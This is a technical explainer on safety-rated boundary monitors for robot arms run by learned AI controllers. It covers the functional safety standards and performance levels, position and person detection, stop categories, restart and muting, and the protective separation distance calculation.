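# Safety-rated boundary monitoring for AI-controlled machines, and how its hardware and software are certified

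## What does it mean for a boundary monitor to be safety-rated?

A safety-rated boundary monitor is a combination of sensors, logic and switching outputs that watches a machine and forces it into a safe state when the machine, or a person near it, crosses a defined limit in space. Factories have long used such monitors around presses and robots. For example, a laser scanner mounted near the floor stops a robot when someone walks into the robot's working area. "Safety-rated" means that someone has shown that the monitor meets a stated level of a functional safety standard, for a stated function and under stated conditions of use, which is a narrower claim than "safe". The rating matters more when learned software controls the machine, because nobody can write down in advance everything such software will do. The monitor therefore has to enforce the limit whatever motion the software commands.

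For example, a robot arm might stand on a fixed base in a factory, next to an aisle where employees walk. The arm moves parts from bins to a conveyor. Its AI controller is a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images into motion commands. The safety monitor is separate equipment that supervises the controller. The arm can reach over the aisle, so the designer has drawn a boundary, a vertical plane along the aisle's edge, that no part of the arm, its gripper or its load may cross. On the arm's side of the plane is the bin zone, a strip of floor that employees may enter to swap an empty bin for a full one. The arm must stand still while anyone is in the bin zone.

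### Basic terms

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system responding correctly. It includes a switch that cuts motor power when someone opens a gate in a fence, but not the fence itself, which works without a control system.

A safety function is a machine function whose failure would immediately increase the risk of injury. The arm has two. The boundary function stops the arm before it crosses the plane, and the bin-zone function stops it when a person steps into the zone. Both put the arm in the same safe state, a condition in which the relevant hazard is under control. In this state, the arm is at a standstill with its brakes on and its gripper still holding its load.

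A random failure comes from hardware that wears out or breaks, such as a relay whose contacts weld together. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but engineers can measure the failure rate across many relays and use it in calculations. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, software or use. If a technician sets the boundary ten centimetres too far out, the monitor will let the arm into the aisle every time, and no failure rate describes that. The standards guard against such mistakes by requiring certain working methods, mainly written specifications, reviews and tests. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German social accident insurers, the current edition of that standard explicitly requires a functional safety plan to protect against systematic failures.

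Suppliers often describe safety monitors as deterministic, meaning that a monitor gives the same output for the same inputs and internal state, within a known maximum time. Engineers can therefore test the monitor and calculate how late a stop can come, but determinism does not make the output correct. Suppose the monitor calculates the position of the gripper's tip from the joint angles and a stored gripper length of 150 millimetres, and a technician then fits a gripper of 250 millimetres. The tip can now pass 100 millimetres beyond the boundary while the monitor reports, on time in every cycle, that there is no violation. Determinism also does not distinguish the monitor from the policy, since a neural network with frozen weights and bounded computing time can be deterministic too. The useful difference is that the monitor has a short written specification against which an engineer can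 check its output.

### The standards and their scales

Four standards govern most of what follows. They come from two bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

| Standard | Covers | Scale | Part in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in any industry | SIL 1 to 4 | Makers of scanners and safety controllers design to it |
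| ISO 13849-1 | Safety-related parts of machine controls, in any technology, including hydraulic and pneumatic | PL a to e | Rates each complete safety function |
| IEC 62061 | Safety-related control systems of machines | SIL 1 to 3 | Alternative to ISO 13849-1 |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots (Part 1) and their applications (Part 2) | Uses PL and SIL | Sets which functions the arm needs and at what level |

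ISO 10218 is a type-C standard, meaning it covers one kind of machine. Where it differs from a more general standard, it takes precedence for machines built to it. Its second part, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), excludes places where the public has access, so the people in the example's aisle have to be working adults. It also excludes airborne uses and the hazards that arise when an arm travels on a mobile platform.

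Performance Level (PL) and Safety Integrity Level (SIL) are two scales for the same property. Each level corresponds to a band of PFH, the safety function's average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when needed, so a fault that only stops the arm without cause does not count. Older documents call PFH the "probability of dangerous failure per hour" and write it PFHd, but DGUV explains that the new name made no technical difference. The last column below converts each band into years of continuous running, at 8,760 hours a year.

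| PL | Corresponding SIL | PFH | One dangerous failure, on average, in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| none | 4 | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

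PL d, the level that matters most for robots, therefore means that the probability of a dangerous failure per hour is at least one in ten million and under one in a million. This rate is an average over the service life that the designer assumed, commonly 20 years, and worn parts fail faster after that, so the 114 years at the weak end of the band is not a prediction of how long a single monitor will last. Over 20 years of continuous running, the chance that a monitor fails dangerously at least once is about 16 per cent at the weak end and under 2 per cent at the strong end. A company that ran 1,000 weak-end monitors continuously should expect about nine dangerous failures a year.

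Such a failure injures someone only if the policy sends the arm over the boundary, with a person in the way, before the monitor's own tests or a technician finds the fault. The PFH does not include how often the policy will send the arm over the boundary, which is hard to estimate. But ISO 13849-1 applies only if the function is needed more than once a year. The bin zone clearly meets that condition, and it is prudent to assume that the boundary does too.

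A PL sets requirements for hardware structure and for avoiding systematic failures, as well as for PFH. A design with carelessly written software therefore does not reach PL d, even if its PFH meets that level.

### The rating belongs to the whole function

According to ANSI's *ISO 13849-1:2023*, the safety-related part of a control system begins where the safety input originates and ends at the output of the elements that control power, such as the main contacts of a contactor. For the bin zone, it runs from the laser scanner through a safety controller to the circuits that remove torque from the arm's motors. A PL d rating on the scanner's datasheet covers only the scanner.

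When the PFH of each link is known, the designer adds the values. A scanner at 3 × 10⁻⁷, a controller at 1 × 10⁻⁷ and a motor shut-off at 7 × 10⁻⁷ (invented figures) each fall within the PL d band, but their sum is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the whole function reaches only PL c. When the values are missing, the designer has to use a table that starts from the weakest link. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) work through such a case in *New standards for industrial robots*, where a robot's PL b protective stop in series with a gripper's PL c stop gives a combined stop of PL b at most.

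A detector can therefore be fast or accurate without being safety-rated. Suppose an engineer replaces the scanner with a camera and a neural network that finds people within 20 milliseconds and misses one entry in a thousand. Employees enter the bin zone ten times in an eight-hour shift, so the network will miss somebody about once every 800 hours. If each miss counted as a dangerous failure, the rate would be more than a thousand times the ceiling of PL d. The accuracy figure also doesn't cover a frozen image, a corrupted memory cell or a broken output wire, all of which fall within the scope of a rating. If the stop command passes through the computer that runs the policy, the fast detection is of little use, because no safety-rated path connects it to the motors. ISO 13849-1 offers the engineer little help because, as DGUV points out, its software section contains no specific requirements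 for software that uses artificial intelligence.

### How the required level is set

The designer starts with a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk. Under the standard, the designer reduces risk first by changing the design, then by adding safeguards, and finally by providing warnings and instructions for the risk that remains. For example, a shorter arm that could not reach the aisle would make the boundary function unnecessary. A required performance level (PLr) applies only if the designer decides to rely on a safety function.

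Annex A of ISO 13849-1 contains a risk graph for finding it. The graph is a decision tree with three questions, which Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1* lists as the severity of injury, the frequency of exposure and the possibility of avoiding the harm. Each has two answers:

- Severity: slight, or serious (including death).
- Exposure: seldom or short, or frequent or long.
- Avoidance: possible under certain conditions, or scarcely possible.

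The tree starts at PL a. Serious injury raises the result by two levels. Frequent exposure and harm that a person can hardly avoid each raise it by one, so the highest possible result is PL e.

We assume the arm is strong enough to break bones, so an injury in the bin zone would be serious. Employees enter about ten times a shift, for under a minute each time, which the designer judges to be infrequent and brief. There is no room to step back between the bins and the arm, so a person could hardly avoid a blow. Together, these judgments give PL d.

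The boundary is harder to judge. The possible injury is equally serious, and exposure is frequent because people pass all day. If a passer-by in the open aisle can step out of the way, the graph gives PL d; if not, it gives PL e. With a conventional robot, the designer could argue that employees come to know the path it repeats. That argument is weaker for a learned policy, which may move the robot differently each time. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether the passer-by can avoid the robot, and their disagreement would change the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten. ISO (2023) acknowledges in the standard's introduction that any method of risk estimation will show variance because the criteria are subjective. The annex is guidance for cases where a type-C standard has not already specified the level. ISO 10218 usually specifies it for robots, and the example uses PL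 d for both functions.

An engineer cannot build or test a safety function from the level alone, so the designer also has to write a safety requirements specification that defines each function precisely. The table applies the main items from DGUV's list to the arm. Its entries, including the response times, are illustrative assumptions.

| Item | Boundary function | Bin-zone function |
|---|---|---|
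| Triggering event | Any part of the arm, gripper or load reaches a monitored limit, set back from the boundary | A person enters the bin zone |
| Required reaction | Stop all axes | Stop all axes |
| Safe state | Standstill, brakes on, load held | Standstill, brakes on, load held |
| Required level | PL d | PL d |
| Permitted response time, from trigger to safe state | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
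| Operating modes | All | Automatic |
| Demand rate | Unknown; assumed several times a day | About ten times a shift |
| Loss of power | Springs close the brakes | Springs close the brakes |
| Detected fault in the monitor | Stop, and block restart | Stop, and block restart |
| Restart | Manual reset after a check of the arm | Manual reset from outside, with the zone empty |

The full list also includes the interfaces with the rest of the control system and the order of priority when two functions conflict. Some entries guard against misuse by the people who will use the machine. For instance, the reset has to respond to a change of signal, so that an employee cannot tape the button down and have the arm restart by itself. The standard also requires the designer to keep the motivation to defeat a safety function as low as possible. This matters in the bin zone, where every swap interrupts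 production. Somebody then has to review the specification before design begins, while a wrong entry is still easy to correct.

### What ISO 10218 changed in 2025

Until 2025 the robot standard left little to decide about levels. It required PL d with Category 3, a hardware structure in which a single fault does not disable the function, or an equivalent in SIL terms. The requirement applied to the safety-related control functions of every industrial robot, whatever its size. The editions published in February 2025, which the EU has recognised as harmonised standards since September 2026, largely abandon this blanket rule. Part 2 now lists the safety functions of a robot application one by one and gives each a default level. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reproduces four of them:

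- The emergency stop is mandatory, with a default of PL c or SIL 1.
- The protective stop, which a device such as the scanner triggers, is mandatory, with a default of PL d or SIL 2.
- Reduced speed, a limit of at most 250 millimetres per second, is mandatory, with a default of PL d or SIL 2.
- The enabling function, by which an operator must hold a switch for the robot to move, is required under certain conditions, with a default of PL d or SIL 2.

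The emergency stop has a lower level because a person has to notice the danger and press the button, so it only backs up other measures. Employees in the bin zone depend on the protective stop, which requires no action from them.

The list of required safety functions has also grown, from just a few in the 2011 edition of Part 1 to more than 20 in the new one, according to Nelson Shea (2025) in *Warning! Explicit Content*. She chaired the ISO working group responsible for the revision and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. She writes that every robot manufacturer now has gaps to close, but also that much of the revision states explicitly what careful readers had already found implied.

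Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes. A Class I robot must meet three conditions: its moving parts weigh 10 kilograms or less, its tool cannot exceed 250 millimetres per second, and it cannot press with more than 50 newtons. These limits apply to the most the arm could physically do. A manufacturer cannot bring a stronger arm into Class I by adding a software limit, because that limit would itself be a safety function that needs a rating. Ferraro and colleagues trace the 50-newton limit to University of Mainz research on the onset of pain, in which that force was below the threshold for every part of the body studied. A failed safety function on a Class I robot can do little harm, so PL b or SIL 1 is enough for the robot's own safety functions.

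All other robots, including the arm beside the aisle, belong to Class II. Their own safety functions must still meet the old level, but manufacturers have more freedom in how to reach it. They may keep PL d with Category 3 or its SIL equivalent, or use another structure at PL d or SIL 2 if the PFH stays below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, about one dangerous failure in 258 years. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, a product manager at the automation company wondered whether this would bring single-channel safety solutions into robotics.

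The defaults in Part 2 are a starting point. According to IBF Solutions, the designer can either adopt the level in the table or derive a different one through a more comprehensive risk assessment, for which the standard gives instructions. IBF Solutions calls the table's annex informative, but the standard's own contents list marks it as normative, so deriving a different level is not a free choice. A different level can be justified because the same kind of application can carry different risks, as ISO observes in Part 2, contrasting a small, hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. A level below the default can also save money, because a designer can reach PL b with a single channel that does not monitor itself.

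In exchange, the designer has to justify and document what the table would otherwise have settled. To go below PL d for the bin zone, the designer would need to show that the arm cannot seriously injure anyone, or that a person standing among the bins could get out of its way. The second claim would have to hold for motions that a learned policy has not yet made. A designer who considers avoidance in the aisle scarcely possible would use the same process to specify PL e for the boundary.

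## How does the monitor detect a violation and enforce the boundary?

The arm's two safety functions stop it in the same way but need different information. To hold the arm behind the plane along the aisle, the monitor needs the arm's position, which sensors in the joints already measure. To stop the arm when an employee enters the bin zone, the monitor has to detect a person who carries no sensor, using light, radio waves or sound.

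### Keeping the arm inside its volume

A steel stop bolted to a joint limits only that joint's angle. Safety-rated software can confine each joint to a range of angles (axis limiting) or confine parts of the arm to a volume (space limiting). *Functional safety and SafeMove for OmniCore* (2025), the robot maker ABB's manual for its safety software, shows that a joint can leave its permitted range and trigger a violation while the tool still appears to be in a safe place. Space limiting suits the aisle better, because the arm can reach the same point near the plane with several combinations of joint angles.

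The monitor must first confirm that its position data are correct. In ABB's design, the main computer sends each motor's target position to both the motor and a safety controller. The drive separately reports the motor's actual position. If the two values differ by more than a permitted lag, the safety controller stops the arm. Two processors make this comparison in parallel, so a fault in one shows up as a disagreement between them. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019) describes another layout, in which two encoders (sensors that measure the motor's rotation) feed separate processors, either of which can shut off the motor on its own.

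ABB's comparison of the target and measured positions shows only that the motors are moving the arm as commanded. If the learned policy commands the arm into the aisle and the motors execute the command exactly, the two positions match throughout the movement. The monitor therefore also needs to test whether the position is permitted.

The calculation also depends on a correct starting point. A motor sensor measures the angle within one turn, and counters track the number of turns. If a joint moves during a shutdown, the count can be wrong. ABB's system then allows only manual operation at reduced speed until the arm has moved to a stored reference pose and the calculated joint positions match the stored ones.

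Next, the safety controller calculates where the parts of the arm are in the room. This step, called forward kinematics, combines the joint angles with the known lengths of the links. Many monitors do not model the arm's exact shape but enclose parts of it in spheres, because a sphere needs only a centre and a radius. The whole test then fits in a few lines:

```
Every cycle:
    for each joint:
        if |target angle - measured angle| > permitted lag:
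            stop
    for each sphere around the arm, gripper and load:
        c = centre of the sphere, from the joint angles
        for each plane:
            if n · c + r > d:
                stop
```

Here n is a vector of length one that points from the arm towards the aisle, at right angles to the plane. The product n · c is the distance from the robot's base to the sphere's centre, measured in that direction, r is the sphere's radius, and d is the distance from the base to the monitored limit. Suppose the limit is 1.2 metres from the base and a sphere of radius 0.2 metres encloses the gripper and its load. When the sphere's centre is 0.95 metres from the base, the sphere extends to 1.15 metres and the arm may continue. When the centre is at 1.05 metres, the sphere extends to 1.25 metres and the monitor triggers a stop.

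A box that the arm must stay inside is bounded by six planes, so checking four spheres takes 24 comparisons per cycle. If the spheres at both ends of a straight link are inside the box, everything between them is inside too, provided that the link is no thicker than the spheres. But if the arm must stay out of a box, a link can pass through it while the spheres at both ends are outside, so the monitor has to check the link as well.

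Manufacturers differ in which parts of the arm they check. Epson's *Robot Monitoring Range for a 6-Axis Manipulator* lists four spheres, centred on joints 2, 3, 5 and 6. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Planes*, a plane limits only the elbow and the spheres defined around the tool, so other parts of the arm may cross it. ABB lets the user monitor the tool alone or the upper arm as well. No part of the arm may cross into the aisle, so the designer has to check every part that could reach the plane. The joint sensors do not measure the size of the workpiece in the gripper, so the sphere around the gripper has to enclose the largest workpiece the arm will carry.

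Some functions that resemble safety-rated boundaries are not safety-rated. Mecademic's *Work zone supervision and collision prevention commands* describes a work zone with collision checks and warns that it "is not safety rated". A controller from Brooks Automation has two certified zones, but they test only the tool's speed, and the zones that test its position are uncertified. Even a safety-rated zone may not stop the machine. KUKA offers "alarm" spaces that only send a signal, and ABB's zones do the same if the user selects no stop.

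A function that is not safety-rated can still help avoid unnecessary stops. ABB's path planner can read the safety settings and slow the arm, or stop it before it enters a forbidden zone. ABB states that this is not a safety function, and that violations become more likely when something corrects the path at a lower level, as in its Externally Guided Motion mode. A learned policy that steers the arm through such corrections would benefit less from this function, so the safety-rated monitor would have to stop the arm more often.

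### From the stop command to standstill

In ABB's system, braking begins only after the tool or arm has exceeded the monitored limit. The designer therefore sets this limit back from the real boundary by a distance that depends mainly on the arm's speed and load.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. IEC 61800-5-2, which covers the functional safety of electric drives, defines the functions that carry out these stops. The stop categories are unrelated to the hardware Categories of ISO 13849-1, such as Category 3.

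| Stop category | What happens | Drive function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The drive removes power from the motors at once | Safe torque off (STO) |
| 1 | The motors brake the arm, then the drive removes power | Safe stop 1 (SS1) |
| 2 | The motors brake the arm and hold it under power | Safe stop 2 (SS2), followed by safe operating stop (SOS) |

A modern drive turns a motor by switching power transistors on and off in a complex pattern, which creates a rotating magnetic field. STO blocks the switching pulses, so the field disappears and the motor produces no torque. Werner and colleagues rule out random faults generating a working pattern by themselves. In one design, the drive controls the transistors in two groups that must work together, so shutting off either group stops the torque.

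Two simultaneous transistor faults can still jerk the motor by up to half a turn. With a 100-to-1 gearbox, that would move the joint by at most 1.8 degrees, or about three centimetres at a reach of one metre.

STO does not brake the machine, so a moving motor coasts and a raised arm can fall unless mechanical brakes hold it. The example's specification therefore includes spring-closed brakes. A drone would fall out of the air. An ABB robot also leaves its programmed path while it slows down in a category 0 stop, which is a disadvantage near a boundary, but it stays on the path in a category 1 stop.

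That advantage requires a defined path. ABB disables category 1 stops in one manual mode because that mode has no defined path. A learned policy that sends only the next small movement may have the same problem, so the designer should find out how the controller brakes when the commands end.

SS1 has variants that differ in what happens if braking fails. The time-controlled version, SS1-t, starts braking, waits for a fixed time and then applies STO. Nothing monitors the motor during the wait, and Werner and colleagues point out that the motor could even accelerate. If the wait were 0.4 seconds and the gripper kept moving at 1.5 metres per second, it would travel 60 centimetres before the drive removed torque. The ramp-monitored version, SS1-r, checks that the motor is slowing as planned and applies STO early if it is not. ABB's version works this way and also removes power after one second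 in every case. A designer would need a good reason to choose SS1-t for a boundary next to an aisle.

Category 2 suits machines that must hold an exact position while someone works on them. Under SOS the motors stay powered, and the drive applies STO if they move more than a set amount. The bin-zone function could use SOS to resume faster after each swap, but the specification requires closed brakes. ABB warns that working under an unbalanced raised axis may require PL e, which its system does not provide.

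The drive standard also defines limits that apply during motion. Safely limited speed (SLS) stops a motor that exceeds a set speed, and safely limited position (SLP) stops one that passes a set position. SLP applies to a single motor, so it can enforce a limit on one axis, but enforcing a boundary plane in the room requires a calculation across all the joints. According to Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*, some drives also offer "safely monitored" versions, such as SLS-M. These only report that the motor has exceeded a limit, so another part of the safety function has to trigger the stop.

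### Detecting a person in the zone

IEC 61496 is the general standard for devices that detect people without contact, which it calls electro-sensitive protective equipment (ESPE). It sorts them into Types, mainly by how they handle their own faults. A Type 2 device tests itself periodically, so a fault can remain hidden until the next test. A Type 3 device must switch its outputs off when a single fault leaves it unable to detect. A Type 4 device must also handle an accumulation of faults. Type 2 supports functions up to PL c, Type 3 up to PL d and Type 4 up to PL e.

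A light curtain is a row of infrared beams between a transmitter and a receiver. When an object blocks a beam, the receiver switches off its outputs. Beam spacing and lens width determine the smallest object the curtain reliably detects, which is about 14 millimetres for curtains designed to detect fingers and 30 millimetres for those designed to detect hands. A curtain detects a person only while they are blocking a beam, so it does not detect someone who has walked through and is standing next to the machine.

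A safety laser scanner can monitor an area of floor, which is what the bin zone needs. *nanoScan3 Pro I/O*, a manual from the German sensor maker SICK, describes a scanner that sends out short pulses of infrared light, which a rotating mirror sweeps across an arc of 275 degrees. An object reflects part of the light, and the scanner calculates its distance from the delay. A pulse returns from an object three metres away after 20 billionths of a second. If the calculated position is inside the protective field, an area the designer has drawn, the scanner switches off its safety outputs.

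On this model the protective field extends up to 3 metres and supports PL d. A warning field can extend to 10 metres, but it has no safety rating, so nobody's safety may depend on it. The designer could use it to sound a buzzer when someone approaches the bins, or to signal the policy to slow the machine and avoid a full stop.

A PL d rating does not mean that the scanner sees everything. It looks along a single plane, so a scanner near the floor detects legs but not an arm that reaches over the field from outside. SICK also says that the device does not detect transparent objects and is not suitable for outdoor use. SICK's *microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016), the manual for a larger model, lists further gaps:

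- Detection may be weaker within 50 millimetres of the front cover.
- Depending on the mounting, there may be an area behind the scanner that it does not cover.
- Obstacles block its view, so the designer has to take additional measures if an obstacle creates a risk.

In the bin zone, the designer has to leave the bins out of the protective field because they would otherwise trigger it constantly, but a person could then crouch behind one undetected. An employee could also turn the scanner away to avoid stops. SICK counters this tampering with a reference contour field, which switches off all safety outputs if the scanner no longer detects a known surface, such as a door frame, in its expected position.

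### Rated 3D sensors in 2026

Sensors that monitor a volume can close some of these gaps. DGUV writes that if a 3D zone matches the shape and position of the hazard well enough, people can no longer reach over, under or around the zone. Three technologies now have published ratings, though the sources for those ratings are not equally strong.

| Sensor | Uses | Published rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
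| SICK safeVisionary2 | Infrared light | PL c | Trade press |
| Inxpect radar | Radio waves | SIL 2, PL d, Category 3 | Distributor |
| Sonair ADAR | Ultrasound | SIL 2, PL d, Category 2, Type 3 | Certificate |

SICK's camera measures the travel time of light across a whole image. Issuu's *3D time-of-flight sensor makes cobots safer* describes using it at head height, where the robot stops only if a person's head enters the zone. The bin zone's protective stop needs PL d, so the camera, at PL c, could not provide it alone.

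Radar works through dust and fog that can disturb a laser scanner. *How Inxpect 3D radar sets the standard*, a page by the distributor fortop, gives the rating shown in the table and makes the sales claim that the radar is immune to fog, rain and debris. But metal reflects radio waves, so a person behind a steel bin could stay hidden from radar as well as from a scanner.

The newest of the three, an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair, emits sound and calculates the direction and distance of obstacles from the echoes. Each measurement takes far longer than with light, because sound needs about 17 milliseconds to travel three metres and back. Wiley Industry News' *Adar One 3D Ultrasonic Sensor Expands Safety Concepts in Robotics* (2026) lists the sensor's field of view as 180 by 180 degrees. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), dated 29 June, confirms the ratings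 in the table. Category 2 means the device relies on regular self-tests rather than a second channel.

Sonair and SICK both claim firsts for their 3D safety sensors. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* reports Sonair's claim that ADAR is the first safety-rated 3D ultrasonic sensor for autonomous robots. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* drops the word "ultrasonic", and that broader claim is hard to defend because SICK's PL c camera was on the market by 2023. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* reports SICK's claim to the world's first 3D time-of-flight camera with PL c certification.

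For all these sensors, the hardest problem is interpreting a missing echo. Clara Vu, then chief technology officer of Veo Robotics, explained in The Robot Report that dark jeans may reflect so little infrared light that a sensor misses the wearer's legs. Veo's system therefore counted a space as empty only if the sensors could detect something behind it, and treated all other space, including any hidden by the robot itself, as occupied. It also treated any object large enough to contain a person as a person, unless someone had labelled the object as a workpiece during setup. These rules cause unnecessary stops, but they do not require an algorithm to recognise a human body.

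Another specification, IEC TS 62998, gives special attention to how dependably a sensor detects people under environmental influences, indoors and outdoors, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery safety related sensors used for the protection of persons*. The specification's classes correspond to PL and SIL but deliberately not to the Types of IEC 61496. A European version is in preparation, and iTeh's *Varnost strojev* (2026) lists the draft.

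### Restart, muting and zone switching

Every protective function must let the machine restart, and many must also let material through or adapt to different tasks. Each of these features can leave a boundary unguarded.

A restart interlock keeps the machine stopped after the protective field is clear again, until someone presses a reset button. Without it, an employee could walk through a light curtain and be standing beside the arm when it starts moving again. SICK advises designers to consider an interlock wherever a person can stand undetected between the sensor and the hazard. The bin zone needs one because of the hidden space behind the bins. The button has to be out of reach from inside the zone, in a place where the person pressing it can see the whole zone. Pressing it should only permit a restart, and a separate command should start the motion.

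Muting is the automatic, temporary suspension of a protective function. Typically, sensors suspend a light curtain while a pallet leaves a robot cell, because the machine would otherwise stop every time. A person could walk through beside the pallet, however, or a stuck sensor could keep the curtain suspended. Designers therefore require at least two independent signals in a plausible order, limit how long muting lasts, and make the opening so narrow that the pallet blocks the way. People also need another form of protection during muting. ABB, for instance, mutes some position stops in manual mode so that an operator can move the arm back out of a forbidden zone, but a monitored speed limit of 250 millimetres per second then applies.

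Zone switching replaces one set of limits with another. SICK's *SAFETY BEYOND LIMITS* advertises scanners with up to 128 fields, which a vehicle can switch between according to its speed, load or the curve it is driving. Suppose the designer splits the bin zone in half so that an employee can swap bins on one side while the arm works on the other. When the arm is about to change sides, someone may already be standing in the half it is about to enter. SICK warns that the switch must happen early enough for the scanner to detect that person before the danger arises.

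A conventional robot's programmer can put the switch before the movement, but a learned policy has no programmed sequence in which to place it. One solution is to add a plane between the two halves and let the safety controller disable it only when the scanner is monitoring the other half and has found it empty. The policy can then request the change but cannot choose its own limits.

The wiring should also turn monitoring on when a signal fails. In ABB's system, a signal of zero activates a monitoring function. If communication with an external safety device breaks down, its signals go to zero, so the functions assigned to them switch on. KUKA offers 16 switchable spaces, plus a cell area that nobody can switch off during operation. Monitoring of the plane along the aisle should always stay on too, because no task requires the arm to cross it.

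### Fixed and moving boundaries

A fixed protective field has to be large enough for the worst case, the arm moving at full speed towards a person. Most of the time the arm is slower or elsewhere, so the field stops it more often than necessary. A boundary can instead move with the robot. The monitor calculates where the arm could reach before it stops and where a person could walk in the same time, then slows or stops the arm if the two might meet. This method is called speed and separation monitoring, and the smallest permitted gap between person and robot is the protective separation distance.

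Vendors now sell such systems. ABB added speed and separation monitoring to its controller software in a recent release. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026), a vendor's announcement, describes a system that monitors a 3D zone around an existing robot, slows the arm as a person approaches, and stops it if they come too close.

The moving boundary saves floor space and production time, but it depends on more data. An error in the arm's position, the person's position, the speed of either or the delay between the sensors can make the gap too small. An arm controlled by a learned policy may not continue along a known path, so the monitor has to account for everywhere the arm could physically go before stopping, which loses some of that saving.

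A fixed plane is easier to check because an engineer can mark it on the floor, drive the arm towards it and measure where the arm stops. Simple shapes also need less computing time. ABB warns that many or complex zones can overload its controller and recommends using fewer, simpler ones. However, a plane or box rarely matches the real hazard exactly, so the arm loses some space it could have used safely. Along the aisle that loss is small, so a fixed plane is the better choice. In the bin zone a moving boundary might save time, but the arm has to stand still whenever someone is inside, so a fixed field is enough.

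## How far ahead of the boundary must the monitor act?

When an employee steps into the bin zone, the arm keeps moving for a fraction of a second while the scanner detects the employee, the stop signal reaches the motors, and the motors brake the arm. The employee keeps walking in the meantime, so the designer has to put the edge of the protective field far enough from the arm that even the slowest possible stop ends before the employee can reach it. The problem is simpler at the plane along the aisle, because only the arm moves towards it.

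### The reaction chain

The table breaks the delay into its links. The figures are invented but plausible, and they are in milliseconds.

| Link | What takes time | Typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Sweeps the floor every 30 ms and needs two sweeps in a row to confirm an object | 45 | 60 |
| Safety controller | Reads its inputs every 5 ms and needs another 5 ms to calculate | 8 | 10 |
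| Communication | Sends a message every 10 ms and tolerates one lost message | 5 | 20 |
| Drive | Switches from driving to braking | 5 | 10 |
| Motors and brakes | Bring the arm to a standstill, which takes longest at full speed and full load | 200 | 300 |
| Total | | 263 | 400 |

The worst-case delays from the scanner to the drive add up to a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. Braking takes another 0.3 seconds, so the total is 0.4 seconds, within the 0.5 seconds that the specification allows.

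Much of the difference between the columns depends on when a person enters relative to the beam's sweep. If an employee enters just after the beam has passed, the first detection takes almost 30 milliseconds and the second takes another 30. In the worst case, the machine stops 0.14 seconds later than a designer who relied on the typical total would expect. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 22 centimetres in that time.

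Adding up the slowest times of all five links is justified, even though they will rarely coincide. If late stops are to be as rare as PL d requires dangerous failures to be, then at ten entries a shift, fewer than one entry in 1.25 million can end in a late stop. Nobody can show that from typical values. The slow cases can also share a cause. For example, a burst of electrical interference can make the scanner miss a sweep and the network lose a message at the same moment.

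ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of ISO 13855, covers where to place protective devices and defines response time as a maximum. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a designer who measures the overall response time uses the highest of ten measurements. If the designer calculates it instead, they add a tolerance to the control system's response time and the machine's stopping time.

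Detection that relies on heavier computing involves more steps that take time. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) counts data collection and processing on nearby or remote servers as part of the time needed to detect a worker. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, the distances must account for worst-case execution times and the behaviour of faulty hardware for the function to reach its PL or SIL.

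### The separation formula

For speed and separation monitoring, where the boundary moves with the robot, designers calculate the protective separation distance with a formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots. As Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 moved the formula into a normative annex, so it is now a binding part of the robot standard. It adds six distances:

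**S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr**

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1.0 metre per second. Assume the arm slows at a constant rate when it brakes.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person covers before the arm stands still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Sr | Distance the arm covers during the reaction time | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
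| Ss | Distance the arm covers while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| C | Distance a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.20 |
| Zd | Uncertainty in the person's position | Assumed | 0.10 |
| Zr | Uncertainty in the arm's position | Assumed | 0.01 |
| S | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.20 |

The distance the person walks makes up more than half of the result, and the person keeps walking while the system reacts and the robot brakes. Leaving out the braking phase is therefore a serious error. With the figures above, counting only the reaction time would give 0.57 metres, less than half the distance needed if the person keeps approaching. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* neglects the stopping term because its framework is meant to slow the robot early enough that it never has to stop.

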